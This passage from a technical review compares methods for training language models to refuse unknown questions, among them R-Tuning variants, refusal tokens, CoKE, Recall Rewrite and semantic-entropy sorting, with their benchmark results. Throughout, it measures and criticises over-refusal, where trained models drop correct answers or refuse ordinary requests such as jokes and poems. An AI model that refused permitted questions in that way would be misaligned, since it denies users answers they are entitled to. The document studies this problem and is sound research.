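The MMLU losses look worse than they are, because some of the starting models' correct answers were lucky guesses among four options. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. LLaMA-7B's 26.8% on in-domain questions then corresponds to only about 2% known, and LLaMA-13B's 47.6% on out-of-domain questions to about 30%. After training, these models got 4.4% and 32.5% of all questions right, so much of what they lost was probably luck, and the over-refusal figures for MMLU count lucky guesses as knowledge. The estimate is rough, since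 a model may be able to rule out one or two options without knowing the answer. The 13B model was also far from perfect at choosing which questions to answer, since about a third of the out-of-domain answers it still gave were wrong.

A model is much less likely to guess the right answer to open questions such as those in ParaRel. Over-refusal of 37% to 49% on unfamiliar subjects is a real loss of useful answers.

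### Tests that contain nothing to answer

R-Tuning-R looks best on unanswerable questions, which rest on a false assumption or mention something that does not exist. It refused 97.7% to 99.9% of the questions in the three such sets that Zhang and colleagues used, more than R-Tuning did.

The sets contain no known questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%, and the test cannot measure over-refusal. The higher rates for R-Tuning-R could mean that replacement teaches a model to recognise bad questions more reliably, or only that it makes the model more likely to refuse any question. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because the LLaMA-7B model trained on MMLU also refused 87% to 90% of MMLU's ordinary exam questions.

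Mixing answerable questions into the test would help separate the two explanations. SelfAware has 2,337 answerable questions and 1,032 unanswerable ones, but Zhang and colleagues used only the unanswerable ones.

### Trying to recover the discarded answers

Zhang and colleagues tried to get some value back from the discarded labels with what they call min-loss training. They split the training data in half. On the first half, the model learns to reply "The answer is" followed by the reference answer if it knew it, or by "unknown" if it did not. On the second half, every question has two acceptable targets, the reference answer and "unknown", and the loss is the smaller of the two:

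loss = min(L(reference answer), L("unknown")).

The researchers calculate the loss on the reference answer from its first token only. They aimed to make the correct answer the model's first choice and "unknown" its second.

The formula strengthens whichever of the two targets the model already favours. If the model gives the correct first token a probability of 0.3 and "unknown" a probability of 0.5, the losses are 1.20 and 0.69, so training raises the probability of "unknown". If "unknown" has a probability of 0.2, its loss is 1.61, so training raises the probability of the correct answer instead. The correct label therefore still goes unused as a target when the model gives "unknown" the higher probability, but the method can recover answers that the model has partly learned.

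Zhang and colleagues tested min-loss training on ParaRel. The coverage and accuracy figures in the table are theirs, and the other two columns are calculated from those figures. All values are percentages, and each cell lists R-Tuning-R first, then min-loss training.

| Test questions | Starting model | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
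|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | OpenLLaMA-3B | 44.7 / 26.5 | 82.8 / 91.8 | 37.0 / 24.4 | 7.7 / 2.2 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 44.1 / 41.6 | 86.0 / 85.8 | 37.9 / 35.7 | 6.2 / 5.9 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 44.0 / 48.3 | 87.1 / 88.0 | 38.3 / 42.5 | 5.7 / 5.8 |
| Out-of-domain | OpenLLaMA-3B | 40.8 / 20.9 | 44.0 / 59.7 | 18.0 / 12.5 | 22.8 / 8.4 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 28.1 / 49.2 | 69.5 / 55.5 | 19.5 / 27.3 | 8.6 / 21.9 |
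| | LLaMA-13B | 30.2 / 55.8 | 76.1 / 60.4 | 23.0 / 33.7 | 7.2 / 22.1 |

The only clear improvement was for LLaMA-13B on in-domain questions, where it gave about four more correct answers per hundred and hardly any more wrong ones. The two LLaMA models answered many more out-of-domain questions, but the additional answers were more often wrong than right. The 3B model answered fewer questions on both tests. Min-loss training mostly changed how often the models answered and did little to improve their choice of which questions to answer. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe the result as a trade-off between accuracy and answer rate.

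### One name for several kinds of data

Many later papers compare their methods with "R-Tuning", but they don't all train it on the same kind of data. The original method keeps the answer and appends a statement of whether the model is sure, while several of the reruns replace the answer with a refusal.

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) trained their R-Tuning model to reply "I don't know the answer" to questions it had got wrong and to repeat its own reply to questions it had got right. They therefore used reference answers only to sort the questions, whereas Zhang and colleagues also trained on them.

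In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) also used replacement, but they defined "unknown" very differently. They sampled 256 replies to each training question and replaced the answer with "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. A question that a model gets right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of counting as known. If it does, the model trains on the reference answer to a question it almost always gets wrong.

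*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses the name R-Tuning for a model that is trained, before a round of reinforcement learning, to refuse the questions it got wrong and give the correct answer to the rest. *REIN* (2026), a paper on reasoning and refusal, describes its R-Tuning model as following the original objective, but the model learns to reply "I don't know" to questions beyond its ability.

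Other papers still use appending. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), by a different group, keeps the original training targets and adds a verdict after each reference answer.

*FaithRL* (2026), a paper on training models to reason faithfully, trains its R-Tuning model on a third kind of data. It appends "I am sure" to the model's own correct reasoning and "I am unsure" to its incorrect reasoning. Unlike in the original R-Tuning, "unsure" follows wrong answers in the training data, but the model also trains on its own mistakes.

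| Version of "R-Tuning" | A question is unknown if | Target for unknown questions | Target for known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main method | The one answer checked is wrong | Reference answer plus "I am unsure" | Reference answer plus "I am sure" |
| Zhang and colleagues, R-Tuning-R | The one answer checked is wrong | One of 16 refusals | Reference answer |
| Tjandra and colleagues | The one answer checked is wrong | "I don't know the answer" | Model's own answer |
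| Wei and colleagues | All 256 answers are wrong | "I don't know" | Reference answer |
| *FaithRL* | The model's reasoning is incorrect | Model's own reasoning plus "I am unsure" | Model's own reasoning plus "I am sure" |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | The model's answer is wrong | Reference answer plus "I am unsure" | Reference answer plus "I am sure" |

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) reruns the method under the name Cor-RAIT, short for refusal training based on correctness. It fixes the ratio in advance at four refusals for every ordinary answer, whereas in the original the share of "unsure" examples depends on how many questions the model gets wrong.

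Two papers separately report "R-Tuning" results for the same two models on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Wei and colleagues used replacement, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues used appending. Qwen2.5-7B answered 24% of the questions with replacement and got 11.7% of all questions right, compared with 33% and 19.1% with appending. Llama 3.1 8B answered 68% with replacement and got 25.9% of all questions right, compared with 57% and 32.7% with appending.

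Appending scores higher for both models, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because the rules for sorting questions also differ and Zhang, Wang and colleagues excluded test questions on which any method they compared gave an unusable reply. The figures do show that a new method can beat "R-Tuning" by seven points or more, or fail to beat it, depending on which version of "R-Tuning" the developers chose to run.

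The reruns also show that large losses of correct answers were not limited to the older LLaMA models. On average across four datasets, without access to documents, Wei and colleagues' version cut Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers from 22.7% to 9.8% of all questions and its wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%. Llama 3.1 8B also refused more often, but it got no better at choosing what to refuse. Its correct answers fell from 32.1% to 19.9% and its wrong answers from 53.1% to 33.5%, so its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at about 37%.

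In another rerun, R-Tuning reduced correct answers more on new kinds of question than on the kind used in training. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, trained Llama 3 8B on ParaRel with their version of R-Tuning. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 48.8% to 40.5% on ParaRel, from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA, and from 65.3% to 14.6% on the science exam questions in SciQ.

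### Setting the refusal rate after training

If the model refuses too much, a developer using any of the replacement methods above has to change the data and train again. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by adding a special token at the start of every training target, one kind for refusals and another for ordinary replies. The model learns to produce the token first and then a matching reply.

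Before responding to a question, the model assigns a probability to the refusal token. The developer sets a threshold T between 0 and 1, and the model starts its response with the refusal token only if that token's probability is above T. Raising T makes the model answer more often, without further training.

Jain and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline for reasons such as safety, missing information or abilities it lacks. The training data had about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 contrast examples, which look like requests to decline but which the model should answer. The test had 1,000 requests to decline and 379 to answer.

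A model's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of its refusals were right, and how many of the requests it should have declined it actually declined. Adding the tokens raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940 before any adjustment of the threshold, and wrongful refusals fell from 18.2% to 13.3%. Most of the test consists of requests the model should decline, so one that refused everything would still score 0.84.

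The contrast examples did more to prevent wrongful refusals than the tokens did. Without contrast examples, the model wrongly refused 31.8% of answerable requests with no tokens and 32.9% with tokens. In a separate experiment, training a model to refuse only questions about events too recent for it to know raised its refusals on TriviaQA from about 0% to 15%. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events to the training data prevented this rise.

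Changing the threshold can also increase wrongful refusals. With one refusal token and T set at 0.1, they rose from 13.3% to 22.8%. Jain and colleagues had more success with a separate token for each of five kinds of refusal. Lowering the threshold for the two kinds that the model most often missed raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946, while wrongful refusals rose only slightly, from 11.6% to 11.9%.

The token does not fully determine the reply. The model still refused in 46 of 323 cases after a token for an ordinary reply, and it answered in 29 of 1,048 cases after a refusal token. Many of those 29 answers were to requests for a personal opinion, where the model said it had none and then described the evidence.

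The same tokens would suit replacement data. A developer could put the refusal token before "I don't know" on unknown questions and the other token before the answer on known ones. The refusal token's probability would then provide the confidence score that R-Tuning-R lacks, and the developer could use it to compare the model's answers at different levels of coverage. Jain and colleagues did not test this. The right response to their training requests depends mainly on the kind of request or the date of an event, so they did not need to check which facts the model knows.

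Refusal tokens would not bring back the discarded answers either. If a developer raises the threshold so that the model answers a question it would otherwise refuse, it can only draw on what it had already learned. Jain and colleagues give the example of asking when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". At a low threshold, the model replies that H.G. Wells wrote the book, but at a high one it replies that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

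Choosing the threshold can also require labels. Jain and colleagues chose theirs by comparing the model's tokens with the correct decision for each test request. This takes only one short computation per request but requires knowing which requests the model should refuse. A developer with no labels could still choose a threshold that gives a desired coverage, such as answering 70% of questions, but would not know how many of the refused questions the model could have answered correctly.

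## Sorting by token probability and training on the model's own answers

R-Tuning-U sorts questions without labels, but it needs ten answers to each question and still trains on reference answers. *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes CoKE (Confidence-derived Knowledge boundary Expression), which builds its training data from one answer per question, without reference answers. CoKE sorts questions by the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of its own answer. It replaces the least probable answers with refusals and uses the most probable ones unchanged as training targets.

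### How CoKE builds its data

The researchers started with Llama 2 Chat 7B and 13B. Each model answered every training question in TriviaQA once, in a short phrase, always choosing the most likely next token. The researchers ignored the dataset's reference answers. They tried three ways of turning the token probabilities into a confidence score: the lowest probability in the answer, the probability of its first token, and the product of all the probabilities. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.90, 0.50 and 0.95, the scores are 0.50, 0.90 and 0.43.

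The first-token score misses low probabilities later in the answer, for example when a model gives a high probability to a forename but not to the surname. The product falls with every extra token, so it penalises long answers, and Chen and colleagues adjust it for length in the version of the paper published in 2025. The minimum detects a single low-probability token anywhere in the answer, and they use it in their main experiments.

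They then rank the questions by confidence. The bottom 10% get the refusal "Unknow" (the paper's spelling) as their target, and the top 20% keep the model's own answer. They discard the remaining 70%, which leaves about 23,000 examples. For instance, the model named "Auckland" as New Zealand's largest city with a confidence of 1.0, so that answer stays. It named "Numbersixvalor" as the winner of the 2013 Grand National with a confidence of 0.07, so the target becomes a refusal.

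Discarding the middle removes the questions that are hardest to classify. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) also removes such questions. Asaria and colleagues use a similar method with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, but they keep every question. Chen and colleagues give absolute thresholds of 0.4 and 0.99 as well as the percentages, and a check against the reference answers showed that most answers below 0.4 were wrong. A developer who reused those thresholds for another model would need labels to repeat the check.

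### How much one answer reveals

Chen and colleagues tested how well each score separates the 7B model's right answers from its wrong ones. The minimum had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, 0.77 on Natural Questions (NQ) and 0.85 on PopQA, which has many questions about little-known people and things. The first token did slightly worse on all three, and the product did worse only on NQ.

The scores are much less reliable as estimates of how often the model is right. For the minimum token probability, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.26 on TriviaQA and 0.39 on NQ. This matters little when a developer takes the top and bottom of a ranking, which depends only on the order of the scores, but it matters more when the developer uses a fixed threshold.

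Sampling more answers may add little on short factual questions. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) measured the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first meaningful token of a single answer. It compared this with sampling ten more answers and counting how many meant the same as the original. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, the average AUROC was 0.820 using the single answer and 0.793 using all eleven. The single-answer measure was significantly better in three of six comparisons, and the other three differences could have been chance. Combining the two measures raised AUROC by only 0.021 on average. Gabriel and Wang do not expect their measure to catch confidently wrong answers reliably, and the same limit applies to CoKE.

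### Three prompts for each question

A model that has learned to refuse a question might still say that it knows the answer if someone asks. CoKE therefore turns every training question into three prompts:

| Prompt | Target if known | Target if unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Do you know the answer to this question? | "Yes" | "No" |
| Answer this question. | The model's own answer | "Unknow" |
| Are you sure that the answer is [the model's answer]? | "Sure" | "Unsure" |

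The loss has two parts:

L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ) + Σ (P(yᵢ | xᵢ) − P(yⱼ | xⱼ))²,

where xᵢ is one of the three prompts and yᵢ is its target. The left-hand sum is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The right-hand sum is the consistency loss, which compares every prompt with every other.

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9, its own answer 0.6 and "Sure" 0.7. The ordinary loss is 0.11 + 0.51 + 0.36, or about 0.97. The squared differences between the probabilities are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, and the formula counts each pair in both orders, so the consistency loss is 0.28. The consistency loss would be zero if the three probabilities were equal, even if all of them were low, so only the ordinary loss moves the model towards the right replies.

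Chen and colleagues update only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. They aim to change the model's statements about its knowledge without changing the knowledge itself, and earlier research suggests that models store many of their facts in other layers.

### CoKE against its labelled counterpart

The labelled counterpart, IDK-FT, draws on the same TriviaQA training questions. It builds its data as R-Tuning-R does, with "Unknow" as the only refusal.

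Chen and colleagues split each test set by whether the starting model answered correctly. The known score is the share of correctly answered questions that the trained model still gets right. The unknown score is the share of the other questions that the trained model either refuses or answers correctly. The combined score is the average of the two and, like Yang and colleagues' honesty score, is 50 for a model that never changes its answers. Each test had 2,000 questions. Each cell in the table gives the score for CoKE first, then IDK-FT.

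| Starting model | Test questions | Known score | Unknown score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | TriviaQA, in-domain | 76.1 / 80.8 | 74.0 / 78.0 | 75.0 / 79.4 |
| | NQ, out-of-domain | 56.0 / 45.5 | 84.2 / 87.6 | 70.1 / 66.6 |
| | PopQA, out-of-domain | 71.1 / 62.8 | 83.0 / 83.6 | 77.0 / 73.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | TriviaQA, in-domain | 71.6 / 82.5 | 74.9 / 81.6 | 73.3 / 82.0 |
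| | NQ, out-of-domain | 68.3 / 53.9 | 70.2 / 84.6 | 69.2 / 69.3 |
| | PopQA, out-of-domain | 70.1 / 65.4 | 82.6 / 82.0 | 76.4 / 73.6 |

Labels clearly helped on TriviaQA, where IDK-FT kept more correct answers and avoided more wrong ones. Its lead in the combined score was twice as large for the 13B model as for the 7B model.

Chen and colleagues conclude that CoKE does significantly better on out-of-domain questions. That holds for PopQA but is doubtful for NQ, because the combined score weights known and unknown questions equally, although the starting 7B model answered only 16.6% of the NQ questions correctly. Per hundred NQ questions, CoKE kept 9.3 of those correct answers and IDK-FT kept 7.6. On the questions the starting model had got wrong, CoKE still gave about 13.2 wrong answers per hundred NQ questions and IDK-FT about 10.3. CoKE therefore kept 1.7 more correct answers per hundred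 but gave about 2.8 more wrong ones.

The 13B models had almost the same combined score on NQ, but by the same calculation, CoKE kept about three more correct answers per hundred than IDK-FT and gave about eleven more wrong ones. On PopQA, CoKE kept one or two more correct answers per hundred, and its rate of wrong answers was within half a point of IDK-FT's.

The known scores also give an upper limit on how much the models over-refuse. On NQ, the 7B model lost 44.0% of its known answers after CoKE and 54.5% after IDK-FT, but it may have replaced some of them with wrong answers rather than refusals. Chen and colleagues report refusals and wrong answers separately for the 7B model on TriviaQA. After CoKE, it refused 22.3% of the known questions and got 1.6% wrong. It answered about 51% of all the TriviaQA questions, and about 71% of those answers were correct.

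IDK-FT may refuse more on new kinds of question because its training data contained more refusals. If that data reflected the 7B model's error rate on the TriviaQA test, about 55% of IDK-FT's training targets were refusals, compared with a third of CoKE's. Cheng and colleagues found that training on more refusals makes a model refuse more often. A developer with labels could also choose a lower share of refusals, so CoKE's higher known scores may not come from sorting without labels.

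### What the consistency loss contributes

Chen and colleagues trained the 7B model again without the consistency loss:

| Training | TriviaQA | NQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoKE | 75.0 | 70.1 | 77.0 |
| CoKE without the consistency loss | 75.6 | 69.2 | 74.8 |
| IDK-FT | 79.4 | 66.6 | 73.2 |

The consistency loss accounts for 0.9 points of CoKE's 3.5-point lead over IDK-FT on NQ and 2.2 points of its 3.8-point lead on PopQA. The rest could come from the sorting, the removal of questions with middling confidence, the extra prompts, the training targets or the share of refusals, since CoKE and IDK-FT differ in all of these. The choice of confidence score matters less, since training with the first token's probability or the product of the token probabilities instead of the minimum lowered the combined score by at most 1.1 points.

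The consistency loss had a much larger effect on whether the model contradicted itself. When the researchers asked the model the same TriviaQA question in two different ways, its replies about whether it knew the answer agreed 92.1% of the time with the loss and 46.3% without it.

### What a model learns from its own answers

Training a model on its own answers asks it to state nothing unfamiliar, so it avoids the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found.

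Experiments with longer texts suggest that familiar targets can be better than accurate ones. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares training on Wikipedia text with training on the model's own descriptions of people, plots and medical terms. To filter the model's descriptions, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true. They removed the claims the probe classified as false, and if no claims remained, they used a refusal as the target.

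After Mistral 7B was trained on its own descriptions, filtered with the probe, 76.6% of the claims in its biographies were correct, compared with 54.9% after training on Wikipedia. Filtering the descriptions against Wikipedia instead gave 69.5%. The probe gave the best result for all three models in all three subjects, although it needed labels for claims about 150 to 250 people, titles or terms. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025), on answering questions about products, reports that Llama 3 hallucinated about as little after training on its own answers as after training on those of GPT-4o, a more capable model. It suggests that this is because the model's own answers are familiar to it.

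The disadvantage is that the model also trains on its mistakes. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had a small Qwen model answer 3,000 trivia questions and trained it on its answers, then repeated the process for five rounds. Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test hardly changed, falling from 57.3% to 56.7%, but the model became more confident. On the 20% of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. Training only on the more confident half of its answers made overconfidence worse, although the researchers ran that variant only once.

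Sumit and colleagues show that self-training does not have to increase confidence. If a model trains once on random samples from its own distribution p, the average change is zero:

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0.

When a model trains on answers sampled from itself, unlikely answers appear rarely but have a large effect when they do, which balances the effect of the likely ones. CoKE takes the most likely token at every step, so unlikely answers never appear and nothing balances the likely ones. It is a milder case than five rounds of training on answers alone, because it trains for only one round and includes refusals.

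In CoKE, training on the answer probably changes the model little, because the answer's tokens already have probabilities above 0.99 and each adds at most 0.01 to the loss. Training on "Yes" and "Sure" is likely to do more harm, because it teaches the model to express confidence in an answer that may be false. The errors that remain after training are mostly confident ones. On TriviaQA, CoKE's 7B model still gave wrong answers to 26.0% of the questions that the starting model had got wrong. Average confidence was 0.75 on the questions it still answered wrongly and 0.52 on the ones it learned to refuse.

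One remedy is to keep only the model's correct answers, as Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues did. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) likewise samples answers to TriviaQA questions until one contains a reference answer. The targets are then familiar to the model and correct, but the method needs labels again.

### Fitting written answers to what the model recalls

Another approach starts from answers that people have written and removes what the model does not know. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, call their version Recall Rewrite. They applied it to 3,467 requests and responses written by volunteers, with Qwen3-4B-Base as the starting model and the stronger gpt-5-mini as a helper:

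1. The helper splits each written response into separate claims and marks those that require knowledge.
2. For each of these claims, it writes five questions, and the starting model answers each one twice.
3. The helper judges whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
4. A claim counts as known if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and no more than two produce a contradicting one.
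5. The helper rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

About 79% of the claims that required knowledge counted as known, and 302 responses became refusals. The whole process cost $44. Recall Rewrite is a form of labelled sorting because it compares the model's answers with what people wrote, but it sorts individual claims instead of whole questions.

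The comparison catches confidently wrong answers that CoKE would miss. One written response put dark matter at about 85% of the matter in the universe. The starting model gave 27% in all ten answers, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the helper deleted the 85% figure from the response.

Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with three other kinds of target. FLAME (2024) uses the model's own responses without checking them. UNIT (2025) removes claims from the written responses if the model gives their wording a low probability. The researchers tested the models with requests for descriptions of 500 varied subjects (WildHalu) and 500 people (biographies). Each cell gives the figure for WildHalu first, then biographies.

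| Training targets | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written responses | 2 / 4 | 8,059 / 5,061 | 76.6% / 36.0% |
| Model's own responses (FLAME) | 6 / 6 | 7,882 / 5,066 | 73.0% / 34.0% |
| Written responses without improbable claims (UNIT) | 0 / 3 | 8,111 / 5,043 | 81.2% / 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 / 252 | 6,157 / 2,561 | 84.2% / 56.2% |

Training on the model's own responses worked no better than training on the written ones, so using familiar responses is not enough if nobody filters out the errors. Filtering by token probability made the model more accurate with almost no loss of supported claims, but it did not teach the model to refuse.

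Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but its trade-off was better on biographies than on WildHalu. Compared with training on the written responses, it removed about 7,000 false claims from the biographies and lost 2,500 true ones. On WildHalu it removed about 1,300 false claims and lost 1,900 true ones. Most of its refusals on biographies were justified. In 224 of the 252 cases, fewer than 40% of the claims by the model trained on the written responses were true. On WildHalu, eight of the 55 refusals concerned subjects that the other model described mostly correctly, including the drug Lovenox, about which all 21 of that model's claims were true.

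The model also refused more ordinary questions. In one test, half the questions came from NQ and the other half mentioned things that do not exist. Recall Rewrite raised refusals of the impossible questions from 50.7% to 79.1%, but the reported precision implies that refusals of the ordinary ones also rose, from about 24% to 47%. Refusals of answerable questions roughly doubled in two similar tests as well.

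Some of this caution comes from mistakes in the training data. In 114 of the 302 refusals, the helper had removed at most a quarter of the claims that required knowledge, and in seven it had removed none. One of those seven was a refusal to say whether someone who had eaten no food that day could have eaten pizza. The trained model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing.

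Becker and colleagues then tested whether familiar answers help a model learn to refuse. They trained three models on the same prompts, each with 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary responses, and varied the share of known claims in the ordinary responses. The model trained with only known claims refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies. With an even mix of known and unknown claims it refused 13, and with only unknown claims it refused four. The responses with unknown claims were also somewhat shorter, and the researchers ran this test on only one starting model. But the result suggests that unfamiliar facts in the answers can almost cancel the effect of the refusals, which is a reason to check the target answers for known questions as carefully as the sorting.

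## Sorting by disagreement in meaning

R-Tuning-U and CoKE suit answers of a few words, but people usually want a language model to reply in sentences. A model that writes "Paris is France's capital" and then "The capital of France is Paris" has given the same answer twice. R-Tuning-U treats these as two different answers because it compares the exact text, and longer answers leave more room for the wording to vary. To avoid this problem, a measure called semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before calculating how much they disagree.

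### Entropy over meanings

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the measure to predict when a model's answer is wrong. They sampled several answers to a question, put answers with the same meaning into one cluster, and calculated the entropy of the clusters:

SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C),

where the sum runs over the clusters and p(C) is the probability that an answer falls in cluster C. Kuhn and colleagues calculated p(C) by adding up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the cluster. A simpler version uses the share of sampled answers in the cluster and needs no token probabilities.

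The method treats two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If the question is whom Simple Simon met on his way to the fair, "a pie-man, a horse, a cow and a fox" entails "a pie-man", but "a pie-man" does not entail the longer list, so the two answers go into different clusters. The check includes the question because a short answer like "Paris" is only a complete statement when read with a question such as "What is the capital of France?"

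A second model judges entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small model trained to classify whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They checked it against 300 hand-labelled answers and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text. Each new answer joins an existing cluster if it matches a member of that cluster and otherwise starts a new one. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, each in two directions.

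As an example, suppose a model gives these ten answers when asked for the capital of Australia:

| Answer | Times given |
|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia. | 3 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | 3 |
| Australia's capital is Canberra. | 2 |
| Australia's capital city is Canberra. | 1 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney. | 1 |

The entropy over exact strings is 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 1.50. Grouped by meaning, the answers form two clusters, Canberra with nine answers and Sydney with one, so the semantic entropy is 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33.

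Now suppose the same model is asked where an obscure novelist was born. In ten answers it uses the same sentence every time but names five different towns, two of them three times each, one twice and two once. Entropy over strings and semantic entropy are both 1.50. Entropy over strings is therefore the same for this question, where the model is guessing, as for the previous one, which it nearly always gets right, but semantic entropy is higher for this one.

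### Building the training data

Tjandra and colleagues used semantic entropy to build refusal data in October 2024. Their method has five steps:

1. Ask the starting model each training question at temperature 0.1 and keep the reply as its standard answer.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1.0.
3. Cluster the ten answers by meaning and calculate their semantic entropy.
4. If the entropy is above a threshold, make "I don't know the answer" the target. Otherwise, use the standard answer.
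5. Fine-tune the model on all the questions and targets.

Neither the sorting nor the targets need reference answers. To choose the threshold, however, the researchers trained a model at each of nine values and kept the one that scored best on labelled validation questions.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and took questions from TriviaQA, NQ, the biomedical dataset BioASQ, and SQuAD, whose questions crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages. They removed the passages, so the model had to answer from memory. They used 2,000 training questions and 500 test questions from each dataset, and also trained on a mixture of TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ. They ran every experiment once with complete sentences as answers and once with short phrases.

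Their versions of R-Tuning and R-Tuning-U also trained on the model's standard answers, so the three methods differed only in how they sorted the questions. R-Tuning-U usually marks a fixed half of the questions as unknown, but here it had the same choice of nine entropy thresholds, from 0.25 to 2.25. A question counts as unknown at the lowest threshold if one answer in ten differs from the rest, and at the highest only if all ten differ, since even nine distinct answers give an entropy of 2.16. A model can easily word the same answer in ten ways, so R-Tuning-U may mark a well-known fact as unknown at every threshold.

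### Accuracy-engagement distance

Tjandra and colleagues wanted a measure that counts lost answers as well as wrong ones. If a model answers C questions correctly and I incorrectly in a test of D questions, its accuracy-engagement distance (AED) is

AED = √((I² + (D − C)²) / (2D²)).

This is the distance between the model and an ideal one that gets every question right, scaled so that the worst possible value is 1. Lower is better. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the formula, the example and the results are all consistent with lower being better.

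The example compares two models on a test of 2,500 questions. Both have 70% accuracy on the questions they answer. One answers everything, so it gets 1,750 right and 750 wrong. Both I and D − C are 750, and the distance is 750 / 2,500, or 0.30. The other answers only ten questions and gets seven right, so I is 3, D − C is 2,493, and the distance is 0.71. A model that refused everything would also have a distance of 0.71.

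For a model that answers every question, the distance is its error rate. Once a model refuses some questions, very different behaviour can produce the same distance. For example, a model that gets 62 of 100 questions right and 38 wrong has a distance of 0.38. It could lower this to 0.364 either by avoiding about three wrong answers and losing no correct ones, or by avoiding 13 wrong answers and losing seven correct ones, which is an over-refusal of 11%. The distance therefore cannot replace separate figures for coverage, accuracy and over-refusal.

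### Results

The table gives the average distances. The two columns for semantic entropy differ in which model judged entailment.

| Answers and test questions | No training | R-Tuning (labelled sorting) | R-Tuning-U | Semantic entropy, DeBERTa | Semantic entropy, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, in-domain | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.411 | 0.364 |
| Short answers, in-domain | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
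| Sentences, out-of-domain | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.432 | 0.406 |
| Short answers, out-of-domain | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.482 | 0.473 |

Tjandra and colleagues report a reduction in hallucination rates of up to 30.1% for sentence answers. That figure is the fall in accuracy-engagement distance, from 0.521 to 0.364, rather than a fall in the rate of wrong answers. It is also relative to R-Tuning-U, which did much worse than no further training. The reduction was about 9% relative to labelled sorting and about 4% relative to no further training.

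For short answers, semantic entropy with the Llama judge improved on the untouched model by about 8% in-domain and 10% out-of-domain. It beat R-Tuning-U by only about 2% in both cases, as expected when the wording can't vary much.

More than half of the in-domain improvement over the untouched model came from SQuAD, for both kinds of answer. For sentence answers, the distance fell from 0.588 to 0.543 on SQuAD but barely changed on BioASQ, from 0.354 to 0.353. The untouched model got most SQuAD questions wrong, so refusing could avoid many errors. When a model starts out answering everything, refusals reduce the distance only if clearly more than half of them replace wrong answers. That is hard on TriviaQA, where the untouched model was right about 80% of the time.

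SQuAD affects the out-of-domain averages even more, because it counts twice, once for models trained on a single dataset and once for models trained on the mixture. On the other three datasets, the average for sentence answers rose from 0.319 to 0.321 after training with semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, every model trained on another dataset did worse than the original model, whichever method sorted its data. Scores for short answers improved on all four datasets, though by only 0.005 on TriviaQA.

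Semantic entropy with the Llama judge did better than labelled sorting in 33 of 36 combinations of answer length, training data and test data. Its lead depended on the training data. For sentence answers, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other after training on TriviaQA, but semantic entropy was ahead by as much as 0.124 after training on SQuAD. As with CoKE and IDK-FT, part of the difference may come from the share of refusals in the training data rather than a better ranking of the questions. Most of the labelled targets on SQuAD were refusals, while semantic entropy's adjustable threshold could keep the share lower.

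The researchers also plotted correct against wrong answers on out-of-domain questions for all nine thresholds. With sentences, semantic entropy with the Llama judge gave the best trade-off across the range. With short answers, no method was consistently best. Each point came from one training run per dataset.

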